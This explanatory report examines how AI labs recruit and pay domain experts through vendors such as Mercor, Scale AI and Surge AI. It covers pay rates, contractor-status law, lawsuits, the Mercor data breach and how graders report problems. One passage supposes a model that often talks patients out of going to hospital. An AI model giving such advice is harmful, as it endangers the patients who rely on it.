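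In its post, xAI promised to "immediately surge" its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields including medicine, finance and safety. By March 2026 it was advertising on its website for bankers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg News' *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026), and one listing required at least a master's degree in a finance-related field. But the company had cut more tutors at the start of March.

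xAI then paused hiring of specialists to train Grok, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (3 June 2026). A fuller Spanish version, Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*, attributes the pause partly to an overloaded human resources department that often couldn't process new candidates. The same people called the pause temporary, and xAI did not respond to a request for comment. Days later, Liang's *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (2026) reported that the company was looking for Chinese tutors, so either the pause did not cover them or it was already ending.

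The number of specialists at xAI probably never grew tenfold. Bloomberg News' *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) describes a team with "hundreds of experts" in June 2026. If that is right, tenfold growth was possible only if xAI had fewer than 100 specialists the previous September. It may have, since it did not say how many it had, but the team as a whole seems to have shrunk since the dismissals.

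The bottleneck at xAI was at least partly administrative. According to the reports, the company couldn't process qualified applicants, and there is no mention that such people had stopped applying. This is fairly good evidence that a lab can run short of experts even without a general shortage, though only weak evidence that no general shortage exists.

In August 2026, Musk told staff at SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, that Grok would train on internal company data, including their own contributions, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). A model can learn what good work looks like from an engineer's finished design, but an expert still has to check whether the model's own design is safe.

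### Which route serves oversight best?

Vendors are usually the fastest route, because they can offer a new project to people who have already passed an interview. Kim puts the average time to fill a post in the wider recruitment industry at about two months, and a lab that employs its experts directly faces some of that delay. Vendors have less of an advantage in finding rare specialists, since even a pool of 30,000 experts may contain only a handful who know a particular weapon or disease. Anthropic reached nuclear specialists through the US government, and would have had difficulty finding them by any of the three routes.

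Quality control depends more on how the lab sets up the checking than on who employs the experts. Suppose each of two pharmacists catches 80% of dangerous doses. If both read every answer and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4%, compared with 20% for one alone. Experts who passed the same interview and learned the same guidelines will tend to miss the same things, so the gain is smaller in practice. A lab could increase it by sending a sample of one vendor's work to experts from another source. That costs extra, and a vendor has little reason to propose it because the second group may find errors that the vendor approved.

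Vendors also serve competing labs, which makes secrecy harder. OpenAI and Google stopped working with Scale AI because Meta, a direct competitor, bought 49% of it in June 2025. Employing people directly removes that risk but doesn't prevent leaks. Business Insider obtained both Snorkel's guidelines for Marlin and xAI's internal emails. An outside expert with access to the lab's own systems could reveal more than vendor workers or direct employees, which is presumably why Anthropic wants auditable records of access.

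A lab's work with its experts can be interrupted suddenly, whether it hires them through a vendor or directly. The labs that left Scale had to move their work to other vendors, and xAI removed about a third of its annotation team in one evening. xAI also lost the head of its medicine, law and science tutors in April 2026, and the head of its finance tutors left as well. Those departures may have done more damage than losing two graders would have, because team leaders know the reasons behind a rubric. A lab's own programme could provide more continuity if it kept the same experts on related projects for years, though Anthropic's postings don't show that it does this.

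For oversight, the lab most needs to know who made each judgement. If it discovers that a pharmacist misunderstood dosing in kidney failure, it has to find every other answer she graded and every rubric she wrote. It can do this if it employs her and keeps proper records. If it buys finished data, it also needs the vendor to attach the same identifier to all her work and disclose her qualifications. Otherwise the lab can remove the one bad grade it noticed, but her other mistakes stay in the training data and the tests.

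## What are domain experts paid, and what sets the price?

In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI models. A year earlier, Mercor had offered thousands of people $16 an hour to label material for Meta. Part of the gap is the difference between a lawyer's work and casual work, but published figures also measure different things. Pay for the same job can look very different depending on whether the figure is the most a recruiter offers, a vendor's average or a worker's annual earnings.

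### Advertised rates

The $400 rate applies to particular openings. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) also lists maximums of $170 for specialists in condensed-matter physics and $120 for software engineers, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) credits the figures to Bloomberg. Edwin Chen, Surge AI's chief executive, gave a maximum of $500 in Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a higher figure in its title. Such rates are probably very rare. A recruiter pays the advertised maximum only if someone qualifies for it, and advertising it attracts applicants who will accept less.

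The job may also differ from the advertisement. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor offered dermatologists up to $250 an hour and poets up to $150. It also describes Katie Williams, who applied for a video editing job at up to $45 an hour and has spent about six months captioning clips and rating generated videos.

Pay ranges and medians are more useful than maximum rates. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, takes its ranges from Mercor's advertisements. The job board AITraining.jobs checks the vendors' public listings every hour and calculates a median for each platform. On 4 December 2026, its rate card, *The AI Training Rate Card*, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate.

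| Field | Mercor's advertised range (Dagens PS) | Lowest and highest platform medians (AITraining.jobs) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine (medians include nursing) | $110–250 | $37 and $180 |
| Law | $60–150 | $20 and $141 |
| Finance (medians include accounting) | $60–180 | $18 and $180 |
| Software and IT | not given | $30 and $110 |
| Red teaming (roles open to US residents) | not given | $50 and $150 |

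The medians differ partly because the platforms hire in different countries, but they vary widely even for roles open to US residents. For those roles, in a category that combines law, medicine and finance, Surge AI's median was $300 an hour and Volga Partners' was $24. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying one. A physician's choice of platform may therefore affect her pay as much as her specialty does.

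Median pay for red teaming is $90 overall and $50 at Mercor, less than its importance to oversight might suggest. Most of these openings are probably for people who try to get a chatbot to break its rules, which takes persistence and imagination more than a professional licence. Anthropic reached its nuclear specialists through the US government, so their pay would not appear on a job board.

### Averages and actual earnings

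Mercor's website listed average pay of $86 an hour in January 2026, according to *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, Fortune, 2026). Later in the year, Dagens PS reported $111 and EconoTimes $110. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, tends to quote higher figures. He said $95 in September 2025, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, and about $125 in an interview cited by Dagens PS. The founder of micro1, another vendor, puts its average at around $100 and says about 70% of its experts make between $70 and $210.

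All these averages come from the companies, and outsiders have not audited them. Mercor also compiled the $31 average for AI trainers in general, from three job sites, and that comparison favors Mercor. Foody has said that Scale and Surge pay about $30 an hour. Both that figure and Chen's $500 maximum could be accurate, because only a few of Surge's many gig workers need to earn the maximum.

Mercor's average could have risen from $86 to $110 without anyone getting a raise, because the average also rises when lower-paid workers leave. Suppose 30,000 people work equal hours at an average of $86, and 5,000 of them earn $16. If those 5,000 leave, the average rises to $100 although nobody's rate has changed. The average could rise even after a vendor cut its generalists' pay, if enough of them left.

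Experts' earnings also depend on how many hours they get. *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), a post on Mercor's engineering blog, puts payouts at over $2 million a day, or more than $14 million a week, to more than 30,000 weekly active contractors. The mean payment is therefore about $470 a week, which is equivalent to 5.4 hours of work at $86 an hour, or 4.2 hours at the later average of $110.

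Few contractors are likely to be close to that mean. Angelo reports that some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. If one in ten works 40 hours, the other nine average about an hour and a half.

A few hours a week may suit a salaried physician well. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) mentions a paediatric hospitalist who works 10. EconoTimes describes a radiologist who earned about as much in one hour as another contractor earned in a week. The work is much riskier for someone who depends on it for income. At $150 an hour, 20 hours a week comes to $156,000 over a full year, but only $78,000 if there is no work for half the year.

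Experts may be idle for more than half the year. Fowler (2026), in *I Work in Hollywood*, describes a project that was supposed to last two months at 20 hours a week. She worked 10 hours a week for two weeks before it ended without notice, which was about 12% of the planned hours. Between February and April 2026 she joined and lost seven projects on four platforms, according to an extract in Longreads.

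Some workers earn more. Dzieza (2026) spoke to more than 30 workers for a Verge feature, which a Chinese-language site reposted as *你可能會是下個目標*. One, a playwright, was making $10,000 a month, but a linguist had steady work for a year and then none for five months.

Unpaid time reduces the real rate further. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* reports that Scale AI's contractors complained of lengthy unpaid onboarding. Someone who does five hours of unpaid training before 10 hours of work at $60 an hour earns $40 an hour overall. Brazeal and Shimozawa write that project leads at Mercor recorded completed tasks in spreadsheets and issued bonuses by hand, so they could forget a payment or mistype the amount.

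### What sets the price

A physician who could take another hospital shift will want roughly what the shift would pay, perhaps a little less because she can grade answers at home in the evening. Arshom Foroutan, a physician who works for Mercor, says in Dagens PS that its rate matches his medical pay. Screenwriters and copywriters whose own industries have stopped hiring will accept much less, and long experience does little to keep their rates up if their alternative is a job in a coffee shop. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former content marketer, applied for such a job because she thought it would be more stable.

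Scarcity can push the price well above this floor. Osvald Nitski, who manages products at Mercor, told Fast Company Middle East that the company sometimes looks for named individuals because so few people meet the requirements. But a hard-to-get credential doesn't keep an expert scarce. Dzieza's linguist found that the models could answer even his most obscure questions, and then his project ended. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge, writes problems he believes no model will solve for two years, then watches ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. Labs pay for what an expert knows that the model doesn't, and that can shrink within months.

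Foody says labs want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. This claim makes his company look valuable, so it should be checked against Mercor's totals. Dagens PS reports payouts of over $4 million a day, which would pay for about 36,000 hours at the average rate of $111 an hour. That is 55% more than the 23,000 hours in the earlier calculation, at a rate 29% higher. The comparison is crude because the mix of work probably changed, but hours would not have risen so much if the overall supply of experts were fixed. Particular specialties may still be very short of people.

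Urgency should also raise the price. Matt Fitzpatrick, Invisible's chief executive, told Fast Company Middle East that clients may want 50 experts in a field such as computational biology overnight, and usable data within a week. A hospital that needed cover that quickly would expect to pay extra. Data vendors can often avoid paying extra by approving far more contractors than they need, since it costs them nothing to keep contractors waiting. Dzieza's content marketer described her colleagues jumping on new tasks "like piranhas". In effect, clients get work done quickly because these workers wait without pay. Vendors can't build up a reserve of specialists in fields where there are very few, however, so the rarest specialists can probably charge extra for short notice.

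Pay also depends on how easily someone else can check the work. Suppose a pharmacist at $150 an hour and a generalist at $40 each take 15 minutes to grade an answer. The pharmacist costs $37.50 per answer and the generalist $10. If a pharmacist then has to recheck every answer the generalist grades, the total is $47.50, which is more than using the pharmacist alone. If rechecking one answer in ten is enough, the total is only $13.75. So labs can use cheap labour for captions, where a second person can spot errors at a glance, but not for judgements about dosing. In software, a computer can test whether code runs, but Marlin, the project in which engineers compared versions of Claude Code, needed people to judge whether the code was simple and easy to maintain.

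A lab that hires experts through a vendor pays the vendor's margin as well as the expert's rate. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's contractors receive 60–70% of its gross revenue. At that share, an expert paid $86 an hour would cost the lab between $123 and $143 an hour. Mercor has to cover its operating costs out of the difference.

Mercor's revenue is consistent with this estimate. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, or about $3.4 million a day. Between 60% and 70% of that is $2.0–2.4 million, close to the daily payouts that Brazeal and Shimozawa reported in May. All these figures probably come from Mercor, so the match shows that they are consistent with each other but not that they are accurate.

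### When the rate falls

In November 2025 Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak and paid $21 an hour. It soon offered contractors work on Nova, a similar project that paid $16 an hour, a 24% cut. One contractor who switched told Business Insider that the tasks were the same. Mercor called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which details it disputed.

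Mercor told the contractors by email that the new rate came with steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours. Nova may indeed offer steadier work, since VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, citing Forbes, mentions recent pauses on Musen and cuts to promised hours. But someone who had worked 30 hours a week on Musen would need more than 39 on Nova to earn the same $630. Some contractors wanted to boycott the new project but said they couldn't afford to.

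Musen's workers were mostly doing generalist tasks, such as tagging Instagram videos, so the cut is weak evidence about what happens to physicians. But the complaint is also common among better-qualified people. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that pay fell and demands rose as projects went on. One retail expert's target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. If her hourly rate stayed the same and Mercor paid only for the target time, her pay per task fell by 56%. People with grievances are more likely to talk to a journalist, so Dzieza's interviewees may not be representative of Mercor's contractors.

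Dzieza's account of how vendors price their work helps explain the cuts. A vendor gives the lab a cost estimate, the lab changes its instructions after seeing the first batch, and the tasks then take longer than estimated. Suppose the vendor quoted $100 for a one-hour task and pays the expert $65 an hour. If the new version takes an hour and a half, the expert costs $97.50 and the vendor keeps $2.50. To restore its original $35 margin, the vendor has to cut the rate to about $43 an hour or make the expert finish in an hour. Mercor mostly bills for contractors' hours, which should protect it from some of these losses, but a lab with a fixed budget may still hold it to the estimate.

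For oversight, the shorter target time may do more harm than the lower rate. Labs usually change their instructions to get harder or more precise judgements, and rushing reduces the quality of those judgements most.

### Does higher pay bring better judgement?

Higher pay could improve judgement by attracting better experts or by making the same experts try harder. The first seems likely, since a platform offering $180 an hour for medical work will probably get more specialists than one offering $37. But the reports and listings contain no comparison of how accurately the two groups grade.

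The evidence on effort is more mixed, and it comes from crowdworkers. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more generously paid than the others. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks but not others. They concluded that bonuses help only where extra effort can produce a better result. A bonus might therefore get a pharmacist to check kidney results she would otherwise skip, but it wouldn't give her knowledge she lacks.

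These experiments involved small sums and simple tasks, so their results may not apply to a physician earning $150 an hour. A vendor could test this by paying comparable experts two different rates to review the same answers, with known errors hidden among them. Published research helps little because papers seldom report what their annotators earned, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues found.

A high price doesn't guarantee that the right person did the work. Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* reports that Mercor's leadership accused an early employee, who was managing a project for Anthropic, of embezzling funds. Bonuses worth several hundred thousand dollars allegedly went to his father and brother. A former employee told the outlet that the project required PhD-level computer science expertise and that the manager had his father do most of it. The father may have been well qualified,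 but if the account is true, a client could have paid for a screened group of experts and received mainly one man's judgement.

Payment per task gives experts a reason to hurry. IT之家 reports that contractors on Marlin received $280 for each task, which they said took about an hour. If revisions for Snorkel's reviewers double the time, the rate falls to $140 an hour. An engineer who finishes in 40 minutes with no revisions makes $420 an hour. One who spends two hours trying to break both versions of a security fix makes $140 an hour, though her work may well be the most useful on the project.

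Reviewers can offset this by sending back careless work, because the hasty engineer then has to spend time on revisions. But they can send work back only for faults they notice, and a poorly considered choice between two pieces of code looks much like a careful one. Mason and Watts found that people paid for each completed word puzzle did better work, for less pay, than people paid for each word they found. A vendor could similarly pay for each fully reasoned case rather than for each grade.

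Hourly pay avoids the problem only if experts are paid for all the time the work takes. Mercor's contractors had target times, and software tracked their work to the second. One of Dzieza's interviewees turned the clock off and worked for free when he ran over. The retail expert whose target time kept shrinking used chatbots to help with her prompts, although data vendors forbid this. A lab paying for human judgement may therefore get a chatbot's if its experts are too short of time.

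### Do safety-oriented labs get a better price?

Mercor, a data vendor, got about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from makers of AI models, including safety-oriented labs. Losing many of these clients would badly hurt Mercor, so each has some bargaining power. Fast Company Middle East reports that labs often buy data from several vendors and compare the results. A lab's bargaining power comes from the size of its orders and its freedom to switch vendors, so labs without a safety mission have it too. The rates each lab pays for the same expert aren't public.

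A lab's mission could lower the price, since some experts might accept less for work they believe in. Mark Esposito, a Harvard professor who trained models through micro1, spoke of "a social calling" to keep bad advice away from policymakers. But experts who don't know which lab they are working for can't accept less for the sake of its mission. If they accept a lower rate anyway, the vendor keeps the saving unless the lab has negotiated a share.

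Contracting directly would let a lab use its reputation and avoid the vendor's margin, but the lab would have to do the vendor's work itself. If an expert earns $86 an hour and Mercor charges about $132, the margin is $46. If running its own programme cost the lab $2 million a year, a hypothetical but modest figure, it would need about 43,000 expert hours a year to break even. Direct contracting could make sense for steady work in medicine or finance, but it makes much less sense for a week of computational biology. OpenAI has reportedly hired more than 100 former bankers directly.

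Even at the vendors' prices, a large lab can afford basic checking. At Mercor's October average and a 35% margin, an hour costs the client about $169. Having two pharmacists each spend 15 minutes on each of 1,000 answers would therefore cost roughly $85,000. A safety-oriented lab would pay about the same as its rivals for the second pharmacist, so its mission makes a difference only if the lab is more willing to hire her.

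## What does contractor status mean for the experts and for their work?

Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI treat the experts they recruit as independent contractors, who are legally self-employed. These companies don't owe contractors a minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks, and they pay no payroll tax on contractors' earnings. If an expert is legally an employee, the company has misclassified her and may owe her back pay. The legal tests differ so much that the same physician could be an employee under California law and a contractor under federal law.

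### California's three-part test

California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves all three parts of the state's "ABC" test. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, describes the test. Part A requires the worker to be free from the company's control and direction, both in the contract and in fact. Part B requires the work to be outside the usual course of the company's business, and part C requires the worker to have an established, independent business in the same kind of work.

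A hospital physician, for example, might grade medical answers for a data vendor. She works whenever she likes, but the vendor limits her time on each answer, runs software that takes screenshots of her computer, and gives her a rubric to follow.

On part A, the fact that the physician chooses her hours helps the vendor. The rubric could count for or against the vendor, because any client may tell a contractor what result it wants, and she uses her judgement to decide whether an answer meets a criterion. The time limit and the screenshots are harder to defend, since they control how she works from minute to minute. The vendor would probably fail this part, though a court might disagree.

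Part B looks worse for the vendor. Mercor makes most of its money by billing clients for contractors' hours, so the physician's grading is what it sells. A vendor could reply that it is only a recruitment service and that grading is the lab's business. That argument is more plausible if the vendor only introduces experts to the lab than if it also sets the tasks, reviews the work and delivers the dataset.

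A physician's medical licence doesn't satisfy part C. If a hospital employs her, she has no business of her own. If she has a private practice, a court would have to decide whether grading a chatbot's answers is work of the same nature as treating patients. The vendor would have its best case with a physician who runs a consulting company and grades for several clients.

So the vendor would probably lose, even though she chooses her own hours. California applies an older, more flexible test to some physicians instead of the ABC test, but only for medical services provided to or by a health care entity, which a data vendor is unlikely to be. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm writing for telehealth companies, warns that physicians working as contractors can bring misclassification claims, particularly in states with an ABC test.

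### The federal test in December 2026

Federal wage law classifies workers by whether they depend economically on a company or are in business for themselves. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a new rule for making that distinction on 19 November 2026, and it takes effect on 22 January 2027. Until then, a six-factor rule from 2024 formally remains in place. The department's investigators have used older guidance instead since May 2025, but the 2024 rule has continued to apply in private lawsuits (Mondaq, *DOL Announces Enforcement Position On Independent Contractor Rule*, 2025).

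The new rule has five main factors. Two of them, control and the opportunity for profit or loss, are "core" factors that usually outweigh the rest. The factors might apply to the same physician as follows.

| Factor | The physician's situation | Probably favours |
|---|---|---|
| Control (core) | She sets her hours and can work for competitors, but follows detailed instructions | Contractor |
| Profit or loss (core) | She can earn more only by working longer or faster | Employee |
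| Skill | She brings medical training that the vendor did not provide | Contractor |
| Permanence | Projects are short, with gaps between them | Contractor |
| Integrated production | Her grades become part of a dataset that the vendor assembles | Employee |

The core factors conflict, so the others matter more, and on balance she looks more like a contractor, though the case is close. According to National Law Review's *DOL Finalizes New Independent Contractor Rule* (2026), one of the department's examples treats a delivery platform's location monitoring as no sign of employment, which helps a vendor that takes screenshots. But under the rule, detailed instructions on how, when or where to work may amount to control even if the company calls them quality control. Someone whom a vendor trained to caption videos would have a stronger claim to be an employee, because the skill factor would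 then favor employee status.

The rule binds the department's investigators but not the courts. It also doesn't change state law, so a vendor gains little from it for experts in California.

### The European deadline

The European Union's Platform Work Directive presumes employment where the facts show that a digital labour platform controls and directs the work. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status* explains that the platform then has to prove otherwise. Earlier drafts listed specific signs of control, but the final text leaves many of the conditions to member states, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of Germany's plans. The directive also requires a human to take or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions, which might include removing an expert from a project. Data vendors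 probably fall under the directive, because its definition of a platform covers online work organised with automated monitoring or decision-making.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In August Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, called progress slow. The main Czech provisions were due to apply from January 2027, a month after the deadline. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). A directive generally gives workers rights against a private company only once their country has put it into law, so many European experts probably can't rely on the presumption yet.

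### The lawsuits

None of the main misclassification suits against data vendors is known to have produced a ruling on whether the workers are employees. The case against Scale AI has gone furthest. In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former contributor, filed suit in San Francisco against Scale, its top executives and the staffing firm HireArt. He alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, docked their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated, and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims.

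Scale settled for $12.5 million without admitting liability. King & Siegel report that the court has given preliminary approval, so workers can still object before the judge's final decision. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. New England Biz Law Update (2025) cites an estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 California workers from litigation against Scale. If the settlement covers about that many, it averages $625 to $1,250 each before legal fees. Investors valued Scale at more than $29 billion, so it can afford the settlement without changing how it works.

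Other suits may still be open. Kaufman Dolowich's *‘Hidden Workforce’* (2026), a law firm's notice about a July article in The Recorder, mentions suits pending in a California state court against a "Meta-owned startup" that trains AI systems. The startup is probably Scale, since Meta owns 49% of it. The federal government had been investigating Scale under the wage laws since at least August 2024 but dropped the investigation in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF.

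A proposed class action in May 2025 accused Surge AI of deliberately misclassifying its annotators and denying them the minimum wage, overtime and breaks. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reported the case the day the plaintiffs filed it, before Surge had to answer in court. The outcome is not known.

Mercor faces a larger claim in a suit filed in Texas on 8 May 2026, which alleges that the company misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Mercor answered that the plaintiff must take her dispute to arbitration (Morse, June 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitrators decide in private, often on one worker's claim at a time. If the judge agrees with Mercor, the public may never learn whether the other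 workers should have been employees.

In July, a proposed class action in a California federal court accused another company of misclassifying thousands of college students and other workers. The plaintiffs allege, but have not yet proved, that the company controlled their assignments, pay and methods (Morse, 2026, *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*). Students may find it easier than physicians to show that they are employees under the new federal rule if they depended on the company for their training, but their case under part B of California's test would look much like the physicians'.

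### Working conditions

Workers at several vendors complain about the cancelled projects, shrinking time limits and unpaid overruns that Fowler and Dzieza described. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human*, relying on New York Magazine, adds that Mercor's shifts can be very long and that most of its managers are young and inexperienced.

Secrecy makes some of this worse. Mercor's experts sign a confidentiality agreement before they start, and Futurism reports that the company doesn't tell them whose AI they are training. A physician who is unsure about a case may therefore be unable to show it to a colleague who would know the answer.

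These accounts don't show how common the problems are. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on contact with more than 200 data workers on four continents and long interviews with more than 50 of them. But if 40 of 200 workers had serious grievances, and 30 of those agreed to talk along with 20 of the other 160, unhappy workers would supply 60% of the interviews despite being 20% of the group. Confidentiality agreements probably skew the sample further, because a contented contractor has little reason to risk breaking one. Lawyers also choose plaintiffs with strong complaints.

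Scale told Gazetteer SF that feedback from its contributors was "overwhelmingly positive". That evidence has the opposite bias, since people who quit in anger are less likely to send feedback and those who remain want more tasks. A random sample of everyone who joined a project, including those who left, would be better evidence than either side's stories, and vendors have the names and addresses to draw one.

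### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026 Mercor's contractors learned that hackers might have the company's records about them. The attack began with malicious code that attackers had put into releases of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. The LiteLLM team suspected that the compromise began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security weaknesses, according to TechNadu's *Mercor AI Cyberattack Tied to LiteLLM Project Compromise, Lapsus$ Claims Breach*.

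Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* links the attack on LiteLLM to a group called TeamPCP. A second group, Lapsus$, which is known for extortion, claimed to have Mercor's data. Mercor was the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being hit by the campaign, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor said it was one of thousands affected, which is consistent with an August count by Ofonagoro (2026) in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*.

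Lapsus$ said it had about four terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and storage containing video interviews and passports, though extortionists have reason to exaggerate. TechCrunch saw a sample with material from Mercor's Slack and ticketing systems and two videos that appeared to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI. Mercor said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and had hired outside investigators. Its spokesperson did not say whether the hackers had accessed or misused contractors' data, and did not immediately answer questions from The Record about the claims.

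By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Plaintiffs also allege that Mercor shared its monitoring data with clients and used recorded interviews to train AI models, and one suit says that the company broke federal rules by sharing background checks with partners. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" and complied with all relevant laws.

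One of the federal suits relies partly on an Illinois law about AI analysis of video interviews. Bloomberg Law explains that employers must tell applicants about the AI, get their consent, and follow rules on keeping and deleting the recordings. The deletion rules could matter a great deal here, because hackers can't steal recordings the company has already deleted.

Meta paused all its work with Mercor while it investigated. Mint, citing WIRED, reported that the pause was indefinite and that other major labs were reconsidering their work with the company. Most clients must have stayed or soon returned, since Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million. Contractors on Meta's projects would have borne much of the cost of the pause, because a vendor usually pays them only while there is work.

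The breach may also make recruiting harder. Mercor vets its experts using identity documents and interviews, and screenshots can help it catch someone who hands the grading to a chatbot. But the more a vendor collects for these checks, the more its experts stand to lose in a breach. A physician can't change her face after a leak the way she could change a password. If her hospital's software was open when the vendor took a screenshot, patients' details could also leak. Experts with a good income elsewhere can most easily turn down the work because of these risks.

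Labs also have reason to worry, because if hackers published the rubrics and test questions, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and get higher scores without making the models safer. Lapsus$ did not list such material among what it said it took, though Slack messages could well contain some.

### Reporting a worrying answer

Say the physician notices that a model often talks patients out of going to hospital. She can mark down each answer, and the lab will receive the low grades as data. But the lab may not learn about the pattern, because she has graded each answer separately and the form may have nowhere to describe what the answers have in common. She can write to her project lead at the vendor, but she can't contact the lab directly if she doesn't know which lab built the model.

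A warning that passes through several people can easily get lost. If a vendor's reviewer, its project manager and the lab's data team each pass on 70% of serious concerns, only about a third reach the safety specialists. Each may have a sensible reason for not passing a concern on, such as thinking the lab already knows. Writing a careful report also takes time that a physician on contract may not be able to bill for.

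She may fear losing the work too. One suit against Scale alleges that workers risked termination for raising concerns about working conditions. *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit Over Allegedly ‘Constant’ Exposure* describes another, in which workers on Scale's Outlier platform say they faced retaliation after complaining about the trauma of viewing disturbing material. These are allegations, and they concern the treatment of workers rather than faults in a model. A vendor might be glad to pass on a serious fault, since the client is paying to find them. But a contractor who has seen projects end without explanation can't be sure how the vendor will react, and if she stops getting work afterwards, she may never find out why.

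Whistleblower law gives contractors patchy protection. California's general statute protects employees who report suspected violations of law, so a contractor might first have to prove that the vendor should have classified her as an employee. The state's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report serious dangers, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so few outside graders would qualify.

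Contractors have more protection under some other laws. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act shields a contractor who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The EU's whistleblower directive covers self-employed people and subcontractors' workers, and since August 2026 it has extended to breaches of the EU's AI Act. However, poor medical advice from a model may not break any law. A physician who reports it may then have no legal protection, even though a safety team would want to know.

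A lab could deal with much of this in its contract with the vendor. It could give every project a reporting address that goes straight to its safety team, identify the project by a code so that the expert still doesn't learn the lab's name, and pay for the time a report takes. It could also forbid the vendor from removing anyone for using the address. Someone would have to read every report, including a few that were mistaken or trivial, but that seems like little extra work when the lab has already paid for the expert's attention.

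### When the project ends

When a project ends, the lab keeps the grades and rubrics but may lose the reasons behind them. A finished rubric doesn't show which criteria a pharmacist considered and rejected, or which cases she thought another pharmacist might reasonably grade differently. She may also have noticed a fault she meant to test the following week. If she loses access without warning, she has no chance to write any of this down, and her confidentiality agreement may discourage her from keeping her own notes.

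How much labs lose in this way is unknown, but on some projects the loss is probably small. An engineer who chose between two pieces of code, for example, may have written down everything useful when she explained her choice. The loss is probably greatest with people who wrote rubrics or worked on the same model for months.

A paid handover would be cheap. At roughly $169 an hour for an average Mercor expert, two hours each for 50 experts would cost the lab about $17,000. The lab would have to order the handover at the start of the project, because the experts may have moved on by the time it cancels the work.

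### Why experts may prefer a contract

Many practising experts would do this work only on contract. The paediatric hospitalist who trains models for 10 hours a week has patients to see, and a lab that insisted on full-time work would probably lose her. It would have to choose from physicians willing to leave medicine, a smaller group whose knowledge would slowly go out of date. Guidelines change, drugs run short, and staff adapt in ways that textbooks don't cover. A pharmacist who still works on a ward picks up this practical knowledge every day.

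Contracting also suits work that comes in bursts, since a lab that needs computational biologists for a week has no reason to employ them all year. The experts may like being free to refuse dull projects or to work for several vendors at once. Scale stresses this flexibility in its defence, and it does benefit people whose main job is elsewhere.

But part-time work doesn't have to be contract work. A vendor could employ the physician for five hours a week and let her choose the hours. It would then have to pay for her training, any overruns and payroll taxes. Mercor, which has more than 30,000 people active in a typical week, would also have a lot more administration to do. It would probably respond by hiring fewer people for longer hours. That would suit a former content marketer who wants steady work but not the hospitalist, whom oversight needs more. Even employment doesn't guarantee steady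 work, as xAI's tutors discovered.

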